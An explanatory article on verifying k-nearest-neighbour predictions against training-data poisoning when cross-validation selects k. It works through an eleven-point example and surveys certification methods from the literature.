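# Verifying k-nearest-neighbour predictions against data poisoning when cross-validation chooses k

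## How poisoned training points change a nearest-neighbour prediction

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is a machine-learning method that goes back to a 1951 report by Evelyn Fix and J. L. Hodges. It stores a set of labelled examples, called the training set. To label a new input, it finds the k examples closest to that input, counts each of these neighbours' labels as one vote, and outputs the label with the most votes.

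Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or deleting training examples to change a classifier's output. In *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, Li, Wang and Wang (2023) list video recommendation, document categorisation and anomaly detection among the uses of k-nearest neighbours. They add that many such systems take their training data from online repositories or crowdsourcing, so anyone who can contribute data can contribute a false example.

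Poisoned examples close to an input can outvote the clean ones among its nearest neighbours. Even a poisoned example far from the input can change the prediction by changing k, the number of neighbours that vote, because cross-validation usually chooses k using the same poisoned training data.

### The vote, on eleven points

Which points are closest depends on how distance is measured. Li and colleagues use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, while Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, add up the differences along each coordinate. The two measures agree on a line, so a one-dimensional example works for both.

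Take eleven training points on a line, with two labels:

- label A at 0, 100 and 101
- label B at −7, −3, 2, 5, 93, 96, 105 and 108

The points form two clumps about 90 units apart. Each clump has a few Bs on the outside, with one A in the middle of the left clump and two in the middle of the right. The input to be labelled is 0.2.

With k = 1, the prediction for a test point at 0.2 is A, the label of its nearest neighbour at 0. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are the points at 0, 2 and −3, which are 0.2, 1.8 and 3.2 away. Their labels are A, B and B, so the prediction is the majority label, B. The training data are the same in both cases, so the change in prediction comes only from the change in k.

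### How cross-validation picks k

*Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression* (Kanagawa, 2024) describes k as a key setting that needs careful selection. A small k makes predictions follow every isolated point, including erroneous ones, while a large k smooths over real detail. Practitioners don't know in advance which value suits a given dataset, so they try a range of values and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on labelled data.

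There is an obvious trap in counting those mistakes. If a training point may vote on itself, then with k = 1 every point in the example is its own nearest neighbour, and the count is zero whatever the labels are. Cross-validation avoids this by hiding each point from the voters while the procedure tests it. In the version called p-fold cross-validation, the procedure divides the training set at random into p groups of roughly equal size, G₁ to Gₚ. It then takes each group in turn as the test set and lets the other p − 1 groups supply the voters. For each candidate k the average error is

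$$\text{error}(k) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\text{number of points in } G_j \text{ that the vote mislabels}}{|G_j|}$$

where |Gⱼ| is the number of points in the group. The candidate with the lowest average error becomes the k of the finished classifier. After that nothing stays hidden: the whole training set is available to vote on new inputs.

On real datasets, finding the best k takes most of the running time. Li and colleagues give 1 to 5,000 as a typical range of candidates. On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten training digits, they say the search may take 30 minutes, while labelling one input takes less than a minute.

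Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case in which every group holds a single point. The average error is then the number of misclassified points divided by the size of the training set, so it is enough to compare counts. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) reports that, for nearest neighbours, this takes essentially the same time as the naive count in which points vote on themselves. Azadkia (2019) proved in *Optimal choice of k for k-nearest neighbor regression* that leave-one-out gives an optimal k under fairly general conditions in the related problem of predicting a number instead of a label. That result covers ordinary statistical noise, but not training points chosen by an opponent.

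The table below applies the procedure to all eleven points, with 1 and 3 as the candidate values of k. Each row shows the predictions for one point from the other ten.

| Hidden point | True label | Nearest other point | Vote, k = 1 | Three nearest others | Vote, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | B | −3 | B | −3, 0, 2 | B |
| −3 | B | 0 | A (wrong) | 0, −7, 2 | B |
| 0 | A | 2 | B (wrong) | 2, −3, 5 | B (wrong) |
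| 2 | B | 0 | A (wrong) | 0, 5, −3 | B |
| 5 | B | 2 | B | 2, 0, −3 | B |
| 93 | B | 96 | B | 96, 100, 101 | A (wrong) |
| 96 | B | 93 | B | 93, 100, 101 | A (wrong) |
| 100 | A | 101 | A | 101, 96, 105 | B (wrong) |
| 101 | A | 100 | A | 100, 105, 96 | B (wrong) |
| 105 | B | 108 | B | 108, 101, 100 | A (wrong) |
| 108 | B | 105 | B | 105, 101, 100 | A (wrong) |

The totals are 3 errors for k = 1 and 7 for k = 3, so cross-validation selects k = 1, and the input at 0.2 gets the label A. This label is the default prediction, meaning the one given by the classifier built on the whole training set as it stands.

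All three errors at k = 1 come from the left clump, where a single A sits among Bs. Six of the seven errors at k = 3 come from the right clump. So the right clump determines k for the whole line, even for an input 90 units from the clump's nearest point.

### Direct and indirect influence

An attacker can compromise some systems by poisoning very little of their training data. In *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, the slides of a conference talk, Li, Wang and Wang (2022) cite an earlier attack on a face-recognition network that succeeded 97% of the time with less than 0.2% of the training data poisoned. The figure does not carry over to nearest neighbours, because neural networks learn in a quite different way, but it does explain why people worry about small numbers of bad points.

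Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld proved in *Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors* that computing an optimal attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier by inserting training points is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker who wants to change one particular prediction does not need an optimal attack. In the example, a single well-placed point is enough.

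Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish two mechanisms and illustrate each using stars and triangles as the two labels. In the example of direct influence, most of an input's three nearest neighbours are stars until a poisoned triangle becomes one of the three and changes the majority to triangle, while k stays at 3. In the example of indirect influence, the poisoned point is not among the three nearest neighbours, but its presence in the training set changes the selected k from 3 to 5. The two additional neighbours change the majority from star to triangle.

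The owner of a training set usually cannot tell which points are poisoned, so the analysis starts with the possibly poisoned data and removes points from it. The poisoning threshold n is the maximum number of points assumed to be poisoned. A removal set is a set of at most n points that might be the poisoned ones. To test a removal set, one removes it, reruns cross-validation on the remaining points, and labels the input using the newly selected k. If no removal set changes the default prediction, the prediction has n-poisoning robustness.

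With n = 1 the example has eleven removal sets to try, one for each point, and they fall into a few groups:

| Point removed | Errors, k = 1 | Errors, k = 3 | Selected k | Label of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 7 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | **B** |
| 101 | 4 | 2 | 3 | **B** |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 3 | **B** |
| any one of −7, −3, 2, 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | A |
| any one of 93, 96, 105, 108 | 4 | 6 | 1 | A |

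The point at 0 affects the prediction directly. Without it, k = 1 is still the best choice and makes no errors, but the nearest point to 0.2 is the one at 2, which has label B. If somebody planted the point at 0, then the unpoisoned data give the prediction B, and the planted point changed it to A by being closest to the input.

Removing the point at 101 changes the label in a different way. The point lies 100.8 units from the input and would not be among its neighbours at k = 1 or k = 3, with or without any other single point. The reason for the change is easier to see in the attacker's direction, starting with the other ten points and adding the one at 101.

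Before the addition, the point at 100 is the only A in the right clump. Leave-one-out with k = 1 misclassifies it because its nearest neighbour is the B at 96. With the three errors on the left, the total is 4. With k = 3, the lone A is always outvoted, so all four Bs in the right clump are classified correctly. The only errors are the two lone As, at 0 and 100. Cross-validation therefore picks k = 3, and the input at 0.2 gets the label B.

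Suppose an A is added at 101. At k = 1, the new point and the A at 100 are each other's nearest neighbours, so both are classified correctly and the error count drops from 4 to 3. At k = 3, the Bs at 93, 96, 105 and 108 each now have two As among their three nearest neighbours, so all four are misclassified. The new point is misclassified too, because its three nearest neighbours are one A and two Bs. The error count at k = 3 therefore rises from 2 to 7. Cross-validation switches to k = 1, and the predicted label of the input, 100 units away, changes from B to A.

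The planted point accounts for one of the five extra errors at k = 3 as a test case and for the other four as a voter. It can do both because cross-validation draws test cases and voters from the same data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) observe in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that, in cross-validation generally, poisoned points end up in both the training and validation parts of every split. They instead assume that the defender validates only on a small set of trusted data. For nearest neighbours, such a set would stop a planted point from serving as a test case, but the point would still vote.

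Removing 100 instead of 101 has the same effect, because either removal leaves only one A on the right. The other eight removals leave k at 1. Removing a B from the right clump narrows the gap between the candidates from 3 against 7 to 4 against 6, but does not reverse it.

### Proving robustness and finding a counterexample

Three of the eleven single removals flip the prediction, so it does not have n-poisoning robustness for n = 1. One such removal is enough to prove this, and readers can check it by deleting the point at 101, counting the errors again and retaking the vote. Li and colleagues (2023) call finding such a removal falsification, and compare it to software testing, which tries to find an input that makes a program behave incorrectly.

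Certification is the opposite of falsification and has been compared to software verification. It requires proving that no removal set changes the prediction, and finding a thousand sets that leave the label unchanged does not prove that the next one will do the same. With eleven points and n = 1, a person can check every removal set, but the number of sets grows so fast with n and the size of the training set that nobody can do this for ordinary datasets. A procedure may therefore end with one of three verdicts: certified, if it has proved the prediction robust; falsified, if it has found a removal set that changes the label; and unknown, if it has done neither.

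A method is sound if every prediction it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction, given enough time. Trying all removal sets is sound and complete but too slow for large datasets. Practical methods stay sound but give up some completeness by using over-approximation, an analysis that covers every possible case and perhaps some impossible ones. If the label stays the same in all the covered cases, it stays the same in all the possible ones, so the certificate holds. If the label changes in any covered case, the verdict is "unknown", because that case may be impossible.

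The eleven points are enough to show both outcomes. Suppose we skip cross-validation and assume that either candidate k is possible whichever single point is removed.

For an input at 3 with k = 3, the three nearest neighbours are always in the left clump, which contains only one A, so at least two of them are Bs. With k = 1, the two nearest points, at 2 and 5, are both Bs, so removing one still leaves a B as the nearest neighbour. The prediction is B in every case, so the analysis certifies the input without counting any validation errors.

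The prediction for an input at 106 is robust, but the analysis fails to certify it. The nearest points are the Bs at 105 and 108, followed by the As at 101 and 100. According to the table above, removing 105 leaves k = 1, so 108 decides the label, which stays B. Only removing 100 or 101 changes k to 3, and B still wins because 105 and 108 both vote. The analysis skips cross-validation, so it doesn't track which k each removal selects. It therefore allows k = 3 with 105 removed, a case that cannot happen, in which 108, 101 and 100 vote and the label becomes A.

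This style of reasoning comes from program analysis, where it is called abstract interpretation. It tracks coarse summaries of what a program might do, so that a single calculation covers many runs. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* used it to prove robustness to poisoning for decision trees, which are classifiers that label an input through a series of simple tests.

### What a check near the input misses

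If poisoned points could change a prediction only through direct influence, an analyst could verify it from the input's neighbours alone, by working out how many votes the poisoned points could change. Jia and colleagues derive a guarantee of this kind for a k set in advance, which is 5,000 in most of their experiments. Li and colleagues (2023) describe the approach as unsound, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is correct for a fixed k. They are considering a classifier whose k is chosen by cross-validation on the same untrusted data. A slightly different training set might then select a different k, which a proof about the original value would not cover.

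At the input 0.2, a local check would correctly find the label A unsafe, though partly by luck, because removing the point at 0 already flips the label. Suppose the owner collected that point personally and can rule it out as poisoned. With k held at 1, the trusted point is the only voter, so a local check would wrongly declare A safe. Removing either the point at 100 or the point at 101 still changes the label to B, because cross-validation then chooses a different k.

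A false certificate can occur even when no training point is trusted. With the input at 100.4 and k = 1, the nearest point is the A at 100 and the next nearest is the A at 101, so no single removal can change the label as long as k stays fixed. But if 101 is removed, rerunning cross-validation selects k = 3. The three nearest points are then 100, 96 and 105, and the label becomes B. The check counts the votes correctly for every single removal, but it wrongly certifies the prediction because it keeps k fixed at 1.

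Ignoring the reselection of settings can also make a model look more fragile than it is. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found this in earlier analyses of logistic regression and neural networks, which had held the strength of regularisation constant. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a model from depending too heavily on any few training points. When the defender chose its strength afresh on trusted data, the strength rose as the number of poisoned points increased and partly offset the attack. In the nearest-neighbour example, where the validation data are untrusted too, holding k constant makes the prediction at 100.4 look safer than it is. Determining the direction of the error requires redoing the selection.

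Indirect influence makes the search required for verification much larger, because removing any training point, however distant from the input, may change k. According to the 2022 slides, direct influence requires checking only the poisoning situations near the input, while indirect influence requires checking all of them.

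## Stating the guarantee: which attacks it covers and what must stay fixed

Removing any training point can change k, so a guarantee about a prediction has to treat the choice of k as part of learning. Let T be the training set the user holds. Let L be the whole learning procedure, which runs cross-validation on a set of points, selects k and stores the points. L(T) is then the finished classifier, and L(T)(x) is its label for an input x. The sets that might remain once the poisoned points are gone are

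$$\Delta_n(T)=\{\,T'\subseteq T : |T\setminus T'|\le n\,\}$$

This collection contains T itself and every set that results from deleting at most n of its points. The prediction for x has n-poisoning robustness if

$$L(T')(x)=L(T)(x)\quad\text{for every } T'\in\Delta_n(T)$$

L runs separately on each T′, so each T′ gets its own k. The eleven-point example has 12 such sets for n = 1 and 67 for n = 2.

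Samuel Drews, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni introduced this definition for decision trees in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2020). Their general version lets a user describe other attackers by choosing which sets the collection Δ(T) contains. In one of their examples, a user suspects that an attacker contributed ten points but doesn't know which, so Δ(T) contains T and every subset of T with exactly ten points fewer. Li, Wang and Wang applied the "at most n" version to nearest neighbours in *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (2022).

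The collections are nested, so every set in Δ₁(T) is also in Δ₂(T), and so on. A certificate for some n therefore holds for every smaller n, and a removal set that falsifies a prediction at n also falsifies it at every larger n.

### Robust predictions can be wrong

The definition compares two predicted labels and doesn't use the true label of x. Li and colleagues consider this a significant advantage because users rarely know the true label of a new input. Jia and colleagues instead measure certified accuracy, which requires true labels. It is the smallest share of a test collection that the classifier still labels correctly across all poisoning attacks up to a given size. Because it describes the whole collection, users can't rely on it to decide whether to trust the label of a particular new input.

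The guarantee does not use true labels, so a robust prediction can be wrong. Suppose all eleven points in the example vote on every input. The prediction is then B for every input, by eight votes to three, even at 100.4, which lies between two As. Deleting any four points still leaves a majority of Bs, so every prediction on the line has 4-poisoning robustness. Jia and colleagues found a milder form of this trade-off on image data, where a larger k gave lower accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of poisoned examples grew.

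If at most n points are poisoned, a certificate guarantees that the classifier would have output the same label without them. If the classifier would mislabel x using only the clean points, the certified label is wrong too.

### Which attacks a removal check covers

The definition fits an attacker who has already added at most n points to the clean set, producing T. One of the removal sets consists of exactly those points, so a certificate covers the attack.

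The same check also covers a different attack, in which T is clean today and someone later deletes up to n of its points. The sets that person can produce are exactly the members of Δₙ(T).

The guarantee does not cover future insertions. For example, the input at 3 has the label B, which is certified for n = 1. If an attacker then adds a point labelled A at 3, leave-one-out cross-validation makes 5 errors with k = 1 and 10 with k = 3, so k stays at 1. The new point is the nearest neighbour, and the label changes to A. The certificate was correct, but it covered only subsets of the original eleven points, and the new set has twelve.

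The user can still catch this attack by repeating the check on the twelve points. Deleting the new A changes the label back to B, which falsifies the prediction of A. A certificate against planted points must therefore be computed from the data after the last untrusted contribution has been added.

Altered points are harder, because undoing an alteration takes both a deletion and an insertion. Suppose an attacker flipped the label of the point at 2 from A to B before the user received the data. With the original label, cross-validation makes 2 errors at k = 1 and gets all eleven points wrong at k = 3, so it selects k = 1 and the input at 3 gets the label A. On the data the user holds, the input gets B, and a removal check certifies this label for n = 1 even though one altered point changed the prediction. Deleting the flipped point doesn't restore the A, because the next nearest point, at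 5, is also a B.

| Attack on at most n points | The other training set, compared with the one checked | Covered by a removal certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Points already inserted | Smaller | Yes |
| Clean points deleted later | Smaller | Yes |
| Points inserted later | Larger | No |
| Clean points already deleted | Larger | No |
| Points modified or labels flipped, before or after the check | Same size, with some points replaced | No |

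In *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning*, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues study an attacker who can flip at most m labels in two-class data and wants to cause as many wrong predictions as possible. Their algorithm comes within a chosen fraction of the best attack on average, but its running time grows doubly exponentially with k and with the number of features. The algorithm constructs attacks, and proving that no set of flips changes a given prediction requires a separate analysis. For decision trees, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended the original technique in 2021 to attackers who remove, add or modify data.

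In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that carry a mark, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and later presents an input with the same mark. A certificate for the marked input x is still valid, because it covers the removal of the planted examples. It doesn't establish that the same picture without the mark would get the same label, because the definition doesn't cover changes to the input.

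### Counting every kind of change

Jia and colleagues count all these changes with one number. If D is the original training set and D* the poisoned one, the poisoning size is

$$S(D,D^*)=\max\{|D|,|D^*|\}-|D\cap D^*|$$

which is the smallest number of additions, removals and modifications that turns D into D*. Adding an A to the eleven points gives 12 − 11 = 1. Deleting a point gives 11 − 10 = 1. Flipping a label leaves eleven points, ten of them unchanged, and so gives 11 − 10 = 1 as well. Flipping one label and adding one new point gives 12 − 10 = 2.

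The formula gives the same number when D and D* are swapped, so a guarantee computed on the data a user holds also applies to any clean original within the given distance. Every set in Δₙ(T) has a poisoning size of at most n relative to T, but many sets with that poisoning size are not subsets of T. Jia and colleagues' guarantee, which is based on the gap between the two leading vote counts, therefore covers more attacks than a removal certificate for the same n. However, it covers less of the learning procedure because it treats k as fixed.

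When Li and colleagues run both methods with the same threshold, Jia and colleagues' method has to withstand insertions and modifications as well as removals. This accounts for part of any difference in how often the two methods certify.

### What the hardness of optimal attacks implies

Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding an optimal insertion attack is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker may insert only one point. This does not imply that verifying a prediction is also hard.

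Their attacker knows the training set, the value of k and the distance measure. The attacker has a pool of target inputs, each with a desired label, and may insert b points with any features. An attack's score is the number of targets that get their desired label, and the problem is to find the b points with the highest score.

With k = 1, each target that doesn't yet have the desired label defines a ball centred on the target, with a radius equal to the distance to its nearest training point. An inserted point with the desired label changes the target's prediction exactly when it falls inside the ball. In the example, with k held at 1, an A anywhere between 2 and 4 changes the label at 3, and an A between 5 and 7 changes the label at 6, but no single point does both. In general, an attacker changes the most predictions with one point by placing it where the most balls overlap.

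The proof translates into this question about balls a known hard problem about networks, which is to find the largest set of nodes with no two connected. It gives each node its own dimension, so the number of features grows with the network. When the number of features is fixed, an older algorithm by Crama, Hansen and Jaumard finds the best overlap in polynomial time, though the exponent rises with the number of features.

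The attack is easy when there is only one target. If k = 1, the attacker inserts a point with the desired label at the target's location. For a larger fixed k, about k/2 copies are enough. The hardness comes from making one point affect many targets, whereas n-poisoning robustness concerns a single input. The theorem also covers insertions with a fixed k, while the robustness check covers deletions with k selected again. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether that check is hard or easy.

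The theorem also did not rule out the attacks that Vartanian and colleagues ran. A search limited to ten minutes found ten insertions that changed the labels of more than half of 50 targets, both on handwritten digits (10,000 training points) and on recordings of people's movements (6,000).

Checking each input separately, though, can understate the worst-case accuracy on a whole pool of inputs. Jia and colleagues describe two test inputs for which an attacker can flip either prediction with three poisoned examples, but can't flip both with the same three. Separate checks give a certified accuracy of zero, but the true worst-case accuracy is one half.

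### What must stay fixed

The definition assumes that L is deterministic, meaning that the same training set always produces the same classifier. Otherwise, a predicted label could change between two runs even with no point removed. Several ordinary features of nearest-neighbour software break this assumption unless the user keeps them fixed.

**Folds.** Leave-one-out can divide the data in only one way, but p-fold cross-validation divides it at random. Suppose the eleven points are sorted and dealt alternately into two groups, so that one group holds −7, 0, 5, 96, 101 and 108. Then k = 1 and k = 3 each make three errors in total. Because the groups differ in size, averaging their error rates gives 17/60 for k = 1 and 16/60 for k = 3. Cross-validation now selects k = 3, and the label at 0.2 changes from A to B although no point has been removed.

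Li and colleagues keep each remaining point in its original group when they delete a removal set. This isolates the effect of the removal, but the certificate holds only for that division into groups, so a user who reshuffles the data needs a new certificate.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues let the candidate values of k range from 1 to a tenth of the size of T. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, the maximum is 6,000. If the software recomputed the range after 180 points were deleted, the maximum would fall to 5,982, removing 18 candidates. A proof that the label is the same for every k on the longer list would still hold, because that list includes every k on the shorter one. A check that computes the one selected k for each removal set would not, because it could select 5,990, which the real procedure would never consider. The simplest remedy is to fix the list once and use it for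 every subset.

**Distance and preprocessing.** The distance measure and any preprocessing of the features must stay the same. Many users rescale each feature by its average and spread in the training set, and removing points can change both. This is harmless with a single feature, because shifting and rescaling preserve the order of distances, but with two or more it changes how much each feature contributes to the distance.

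Principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller number of combinations, raises the same problem. Vartanian and colleagues found that using it to reduce MNIST to 32 dimensions cut the attacker's success by 12% to 26%, depending on the number of insertions, and raised the error rate by less than one percentage point. But if the user computes the combinations from untrusted points, those points affect every distance. The user can instead compute the combinations from trusted data, or include this step in L and repeat it for every subset. Repeating it takes a lot of computation and rules out any shortcut that relies on distances staying the same.

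**Feature extractors.** Image classifiers often compare features from a separately trained model instead of raw pixels. In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues used a fixed formula based on the directions of edges, because someone could have poisoned a separately trained model too. When they tried CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, certified accuracy on the CIFAR10 image collection rose by 43% at 500 poisoned examples. They state that this gain assumes nobody poisoned CLIP. The poisoning threshold counts points in T, so it doesn't limit what an attacker might have done to CLIP's training data.

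An input at 1 is equally far from the A at 0 and the B at 2, so with k = 1 a tie-breaking rule must determine which of them votes. Software often chooses at random, which makes it difficult to prove claims about the label. Jia and colleagues instead break ties by ranking the training examples, for instance by a cryptographic hash of each example's features and label, so that the order of the clean examples doesn't depend on the poisoned ones.

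Li and colleagues built their tool with scikit-learn, a Python library. The scikit-learn documentation for *KNeighborsClassifier* warns that if neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant and have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. So the user has to keep the remaining points in their original order when deleting a removal set.

Votes can tie as well. With k = 2, the input at 0.2 gets one vote for A and one for B. The documentation's warning doesn't cover tied votes, but the library's source file does (Vanderplas, Pedregosa, Gramfort and colleagues, *_classification.py*). The classifier sorts the labels and takes the first one with the highest count, which is A. Jia and colleagues also rank the labels but take the last of those that tie, which would be B. Both rules are deterministic, and either works as long as the certificate and the deployed classifier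 use the same one. Ihara Centurion and colleagues avoid ties by making k odd, which works with two labels, but with three labels and k = 3, each label can still get one vote.

Candidate values of k can also tie. If the two cross-validation groups are the left clump and the right clump, k = 1 and k = 3 both have an average error of 4/15, and the label at 0.2 depends on how the software breaks the tie.

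A verifier can allow for every outcome of a tie instead of fixing the tie rules. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni do this for decision trees, with an analysis that follows all the tests when several are equally good. The resulting certificate holds under any tie rule, but it is harder to obtain.

### Choosing n

The user sets the threshold n from knowledge of where the data came from, because it can't be calculated from T. Li and colleagues have in mind someone who collects data from possibly malicious sources but is confident that the number of poisoned points is limited. A limit on contributions can justify that confidence. For example, if a website accepts at most 20 examples per account and its owner wants to allow for three malicious accounts, n is 60. In the experiments, the limit always holds because they insert a random number of altered samples that never exceeds n.

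A user without such a limit can look for the largest n that still gives a certificate, then judge whether an attacker could plausibly have planted more points than that. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni start at n = 1 and double n until the proof fails, then search between the last success and the first failure. They proved that a decision tree's classification of one handwritten seven was robust to up to 192 poisoned points in a training set of about 13,000.

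Setting n too high means fewer predictions can be certified. In the example with n = 8, the removed points could be all eight Bs, so no prediction of B can be certified anywhere on the line.

Setting n too low is more dangerous, because the user can't tell the resulting verdict from a justified one. Suppose an attacker planted the Bs at 2 and 5, but the user assumes at most one poisoned point. With n = 1, the verifier certifies the label B for the input at 3. Without the two planted points, cross-validation makes 2 errors at k = 1 and 7 at k = 3, so it selects k = 1. The nearest remaining point to the input is then the A at 0, so the clean data give the label A.

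## Checking one prediction when k is fixed

If the user deletes points without rerunning cross-validation, k stays the same. Poisoned points can then change the predicted label of an input x only by changing its neighbours, and counting the labels near x is enough to decide whether removing n points can change that label. A verifier needs this count for every k that cross-validation might select.

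### Only the k + n nearest points matter

When the training points are sorted by distance from x, removing at most n of them leaves at least k of the first k + n. These remaining points are closer to x than any later point in the list, so points beyond position k + n never vote.

The same reasoning shows that every possible vote after a removal comes from taking the k + m nearest points, for some m between 0 and n, and deleting m of them. Suppose the farthest voter after the removal was originally at position k + m. Exactly k of the first k + m points remain, so the removal deleted exactly m of them. Any deletions further out don't affect the vote. The slides by Li and colleagues go through these cases in order, deleting one of the k + 1 nearest neighbours, then two of the k + 2 nearest, and so on.

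Let y be the predicted label, and let c_l(j) be the number of points with label l among the j nearest. Deleting a point labelled y costs y a vote, while deleting any other point costs one of y's rivals a vote. The most damaging choice is therefore to delete m points labelled y. That leaves

$$\text{votes for } y = c_y(k+m)-m,\qquad \text{votes for any other label } z = c_z(k+m)$$

If fewer than m of the k + m nearest points have the label y, the first number is negative. A removal can then delete all of these points, leaving y with no votes.

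Apart from ties, this test decides the fixed-k question exactly. If some rival z gets more votes than y, the m deleted points are a removal set that changes the label. If no rival gets ahead for any m up to n, no removal set can change the label, because any other choice of m points leaves y at least as far ahead of each rival. The verifier over-approximates only when it has to allow for several values of k.

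### Finding the smallest removal that works

In the eleven-point example with k fixed at 3, the three points nearest the input at 3 are the Bs at 2 and 5 and the A at 0, so the prediction is B.

| Removals m | Point that comes into view | Votes for B | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 (B) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −7 (B) | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 93 (B) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 96 (B) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 |
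| 5 | 100 (A) | 6 − 5 = 1 | 2 |

The label survives any four removals, although the deciding votes may end up coming from points 90 units away. Five removals change it.

Each extra removal deletes one more point labelled y and brings the next-nearest point into the k neighbours that vote. If the new point is labelled y, it replaces the lost vote, and y's lead over a rival z stays the same. If the new point is labelled z, the lead falls by two, and if it has some third label, by one. The lead never grows, so if m removals can change the label, any larger number can too.

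Li and colleagues prove this monotonicity in another way. Suppose removing a set of i points changes the label, and j is any larger number. Removing the same i points, plus the j − i points that are among the k + j nearest neighbours but not the k + i nearest, leaves the same k voters, so the label changes again.

Because of monotonicity, a single test at m = n shows whether the prediction is robust at this k. Monotonicity also means that if a given number of removals can change the label, any larger number up to n can too. The smallest such number is the minimal violating removal, which is 5 in the table. Li and colleagues need this number as well as the yes-or-no answer because it lets them discard removal sets that take too few points from around x.

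They find it by binary search, starting with the range from 0 to n + 1, where n + 1 means that no permitted removal is enough. They test the middle value, keep the half that must contain the boundary, and repeat until one value is left.

In their worked example, n = 5, k = 2 and the default label is star. The three nearest points are two stars and a triangle, and the five nearest are three stars and two triangles. The search range for m, the number of deletions, starts at 0 to 6, so the first test is m = 3. Deleting three stars from the five nearest points leaves two triangles, which changes the label and narrows the range to 0 to 3. The next test is m = 1. Deleting one star from the three nearest points leaves one star and one triangle. Li and colleagues count this tie as a change, so the range becomes 0 to 1. The last test, m = 0, leaves the label unchanged, so the smallest number of deletions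 that changes it is 1.

If ties went to star, the answer would be 2, because deleting two stars from the four nearest points leaves only triangles. Counting a tie as a change can make a robust prediction look fragile, but it can't produce a false certificate. A verifier that applies the deployed classifier's tie rule avoids this problem.

With n = 180, the value used for MNIST, the range holds 182 values and binary search needs eight tests, while trying the values one by one could take 180 tests. The difference matters most if each test counts the labels from scratch. A program that moves outward through the sorted points and updates its counts as it goes would also be fast, since each step changes only one or two numbers.

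For some values of k, the minimal violating removal is zero. At k = 3, for example, the input at 0.2 gets B instead of its default label A even with no points removed. A removal that makes cross-validation select k = 3 therefore doesn't need to include any neighbours of 0.2.

### What the neighbourhood has to look like

With two labels, the prediction survives the worst n removals exactly when fewer than k/2 of the k + n nearest points carry the other label. This is because those removals leave k voters, which include every point with the other label among the k + n nearest, unless there are more than k of them. For the input at 3 with k = 3, the test allows one A. The second A is the eighth nearest point, so k + n can be at most 7 and n at most 4, as in the table.

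With k = 1, the n + 1 nearest points must all have the predicted label, however many labels the dataset has. The two nearest points to the input at 100.4 are As and the third is a B, so at k = 1 removing one point cannot change the prediction, but removing two can. For an MNIST digit with n = 180, the 181 nearest training images would all need the same label. This is possible in the middle of a dense cluster, since MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, but a single mislabelled image among the 181 rules it out.

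A larger k allows more dissenting points but also takes in a wider area. If k were 5 for the input at 3, the neighbourhood could contain two As instead of one without changing the prediction. However, the third A is the ninth nearest point, so the prediction would survive only three removals, one fewer than at k = 3.

With more than two labels, the predicted label y doesn't need a majority. If k = 5, y can win with two votes when the other three voters all have different labels. The k/2 condition is still sufficient if "the other label" means every label except y, but it is stricter than necessary.

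### Insertions and altered points

A removal brings more distant points into the vote, and an insertion does the opposite. An attacker who wants to change the label of x by inserting m points can place them all at x with the same rival label z. They take m of the k votes and push out the m farthest of the old voters. Only the k − m nearest original points still vote, which gives

$$\text{votes for } y = c_y(k-m),\qquad \text{votes for } z = c_z(k-m)+m$$

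No other placement does more damage, because an inserted point can at most join the voters and vote for z. Each further insertion lowers y's lead over z by two, one or zero, depending on whether the voter it pushes out has label y, a third label or z. The same kind of test, working inward from the kth neighbour instead of outward, therefore determines whether future insertions can change the prediction at a fixed k.

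For the input at 3 with k = 3, if one A is inserted, the Bs at 2 and 5 are still among the three nearest neighbours and outvote it two to one. If two As are inserted, they outvote the remaining B. The prediction therefore survives four removals but only one insertion.

Altering a point can do even more damage, because relabelling a voter from y to z takes a vote from y and gives it to z. If someone changes the label of the point at 2 to A, the input at 3 has two As and one B among its three nearest points, so the prediction changes from B to A.

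Jia and colleagues cover insertions, removals and alterations together in one theorem. Let a be the label with the most votes among the k nearest points and b the runner-up, with s_a and s_b votes. The predicted label stays a for every poisoning size e, counted in changes of any kind, such that

$$e \le \left\lceil \frac{s_a-s_b+\mathbb{1}(a>b)}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

The term 𝟙(a > b) is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours a over b, and 0 otherwise. Each poisoned example changes at most one of the k voters, so it can remove at most one vote from a and add at most one to b. The gap therefore shrinks by at most two per example, and a stays ahead as long as e is less than about half the gap.

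At a fixed k this bound can't be improved, because an attacker who relabels one more voter than the theorem allows, from a to b, does change the prediction. For the input at 3, the three kinds of tolerance compare as follows:

| k held at | Any removals | Any insertions | Changes of any kind (vote gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

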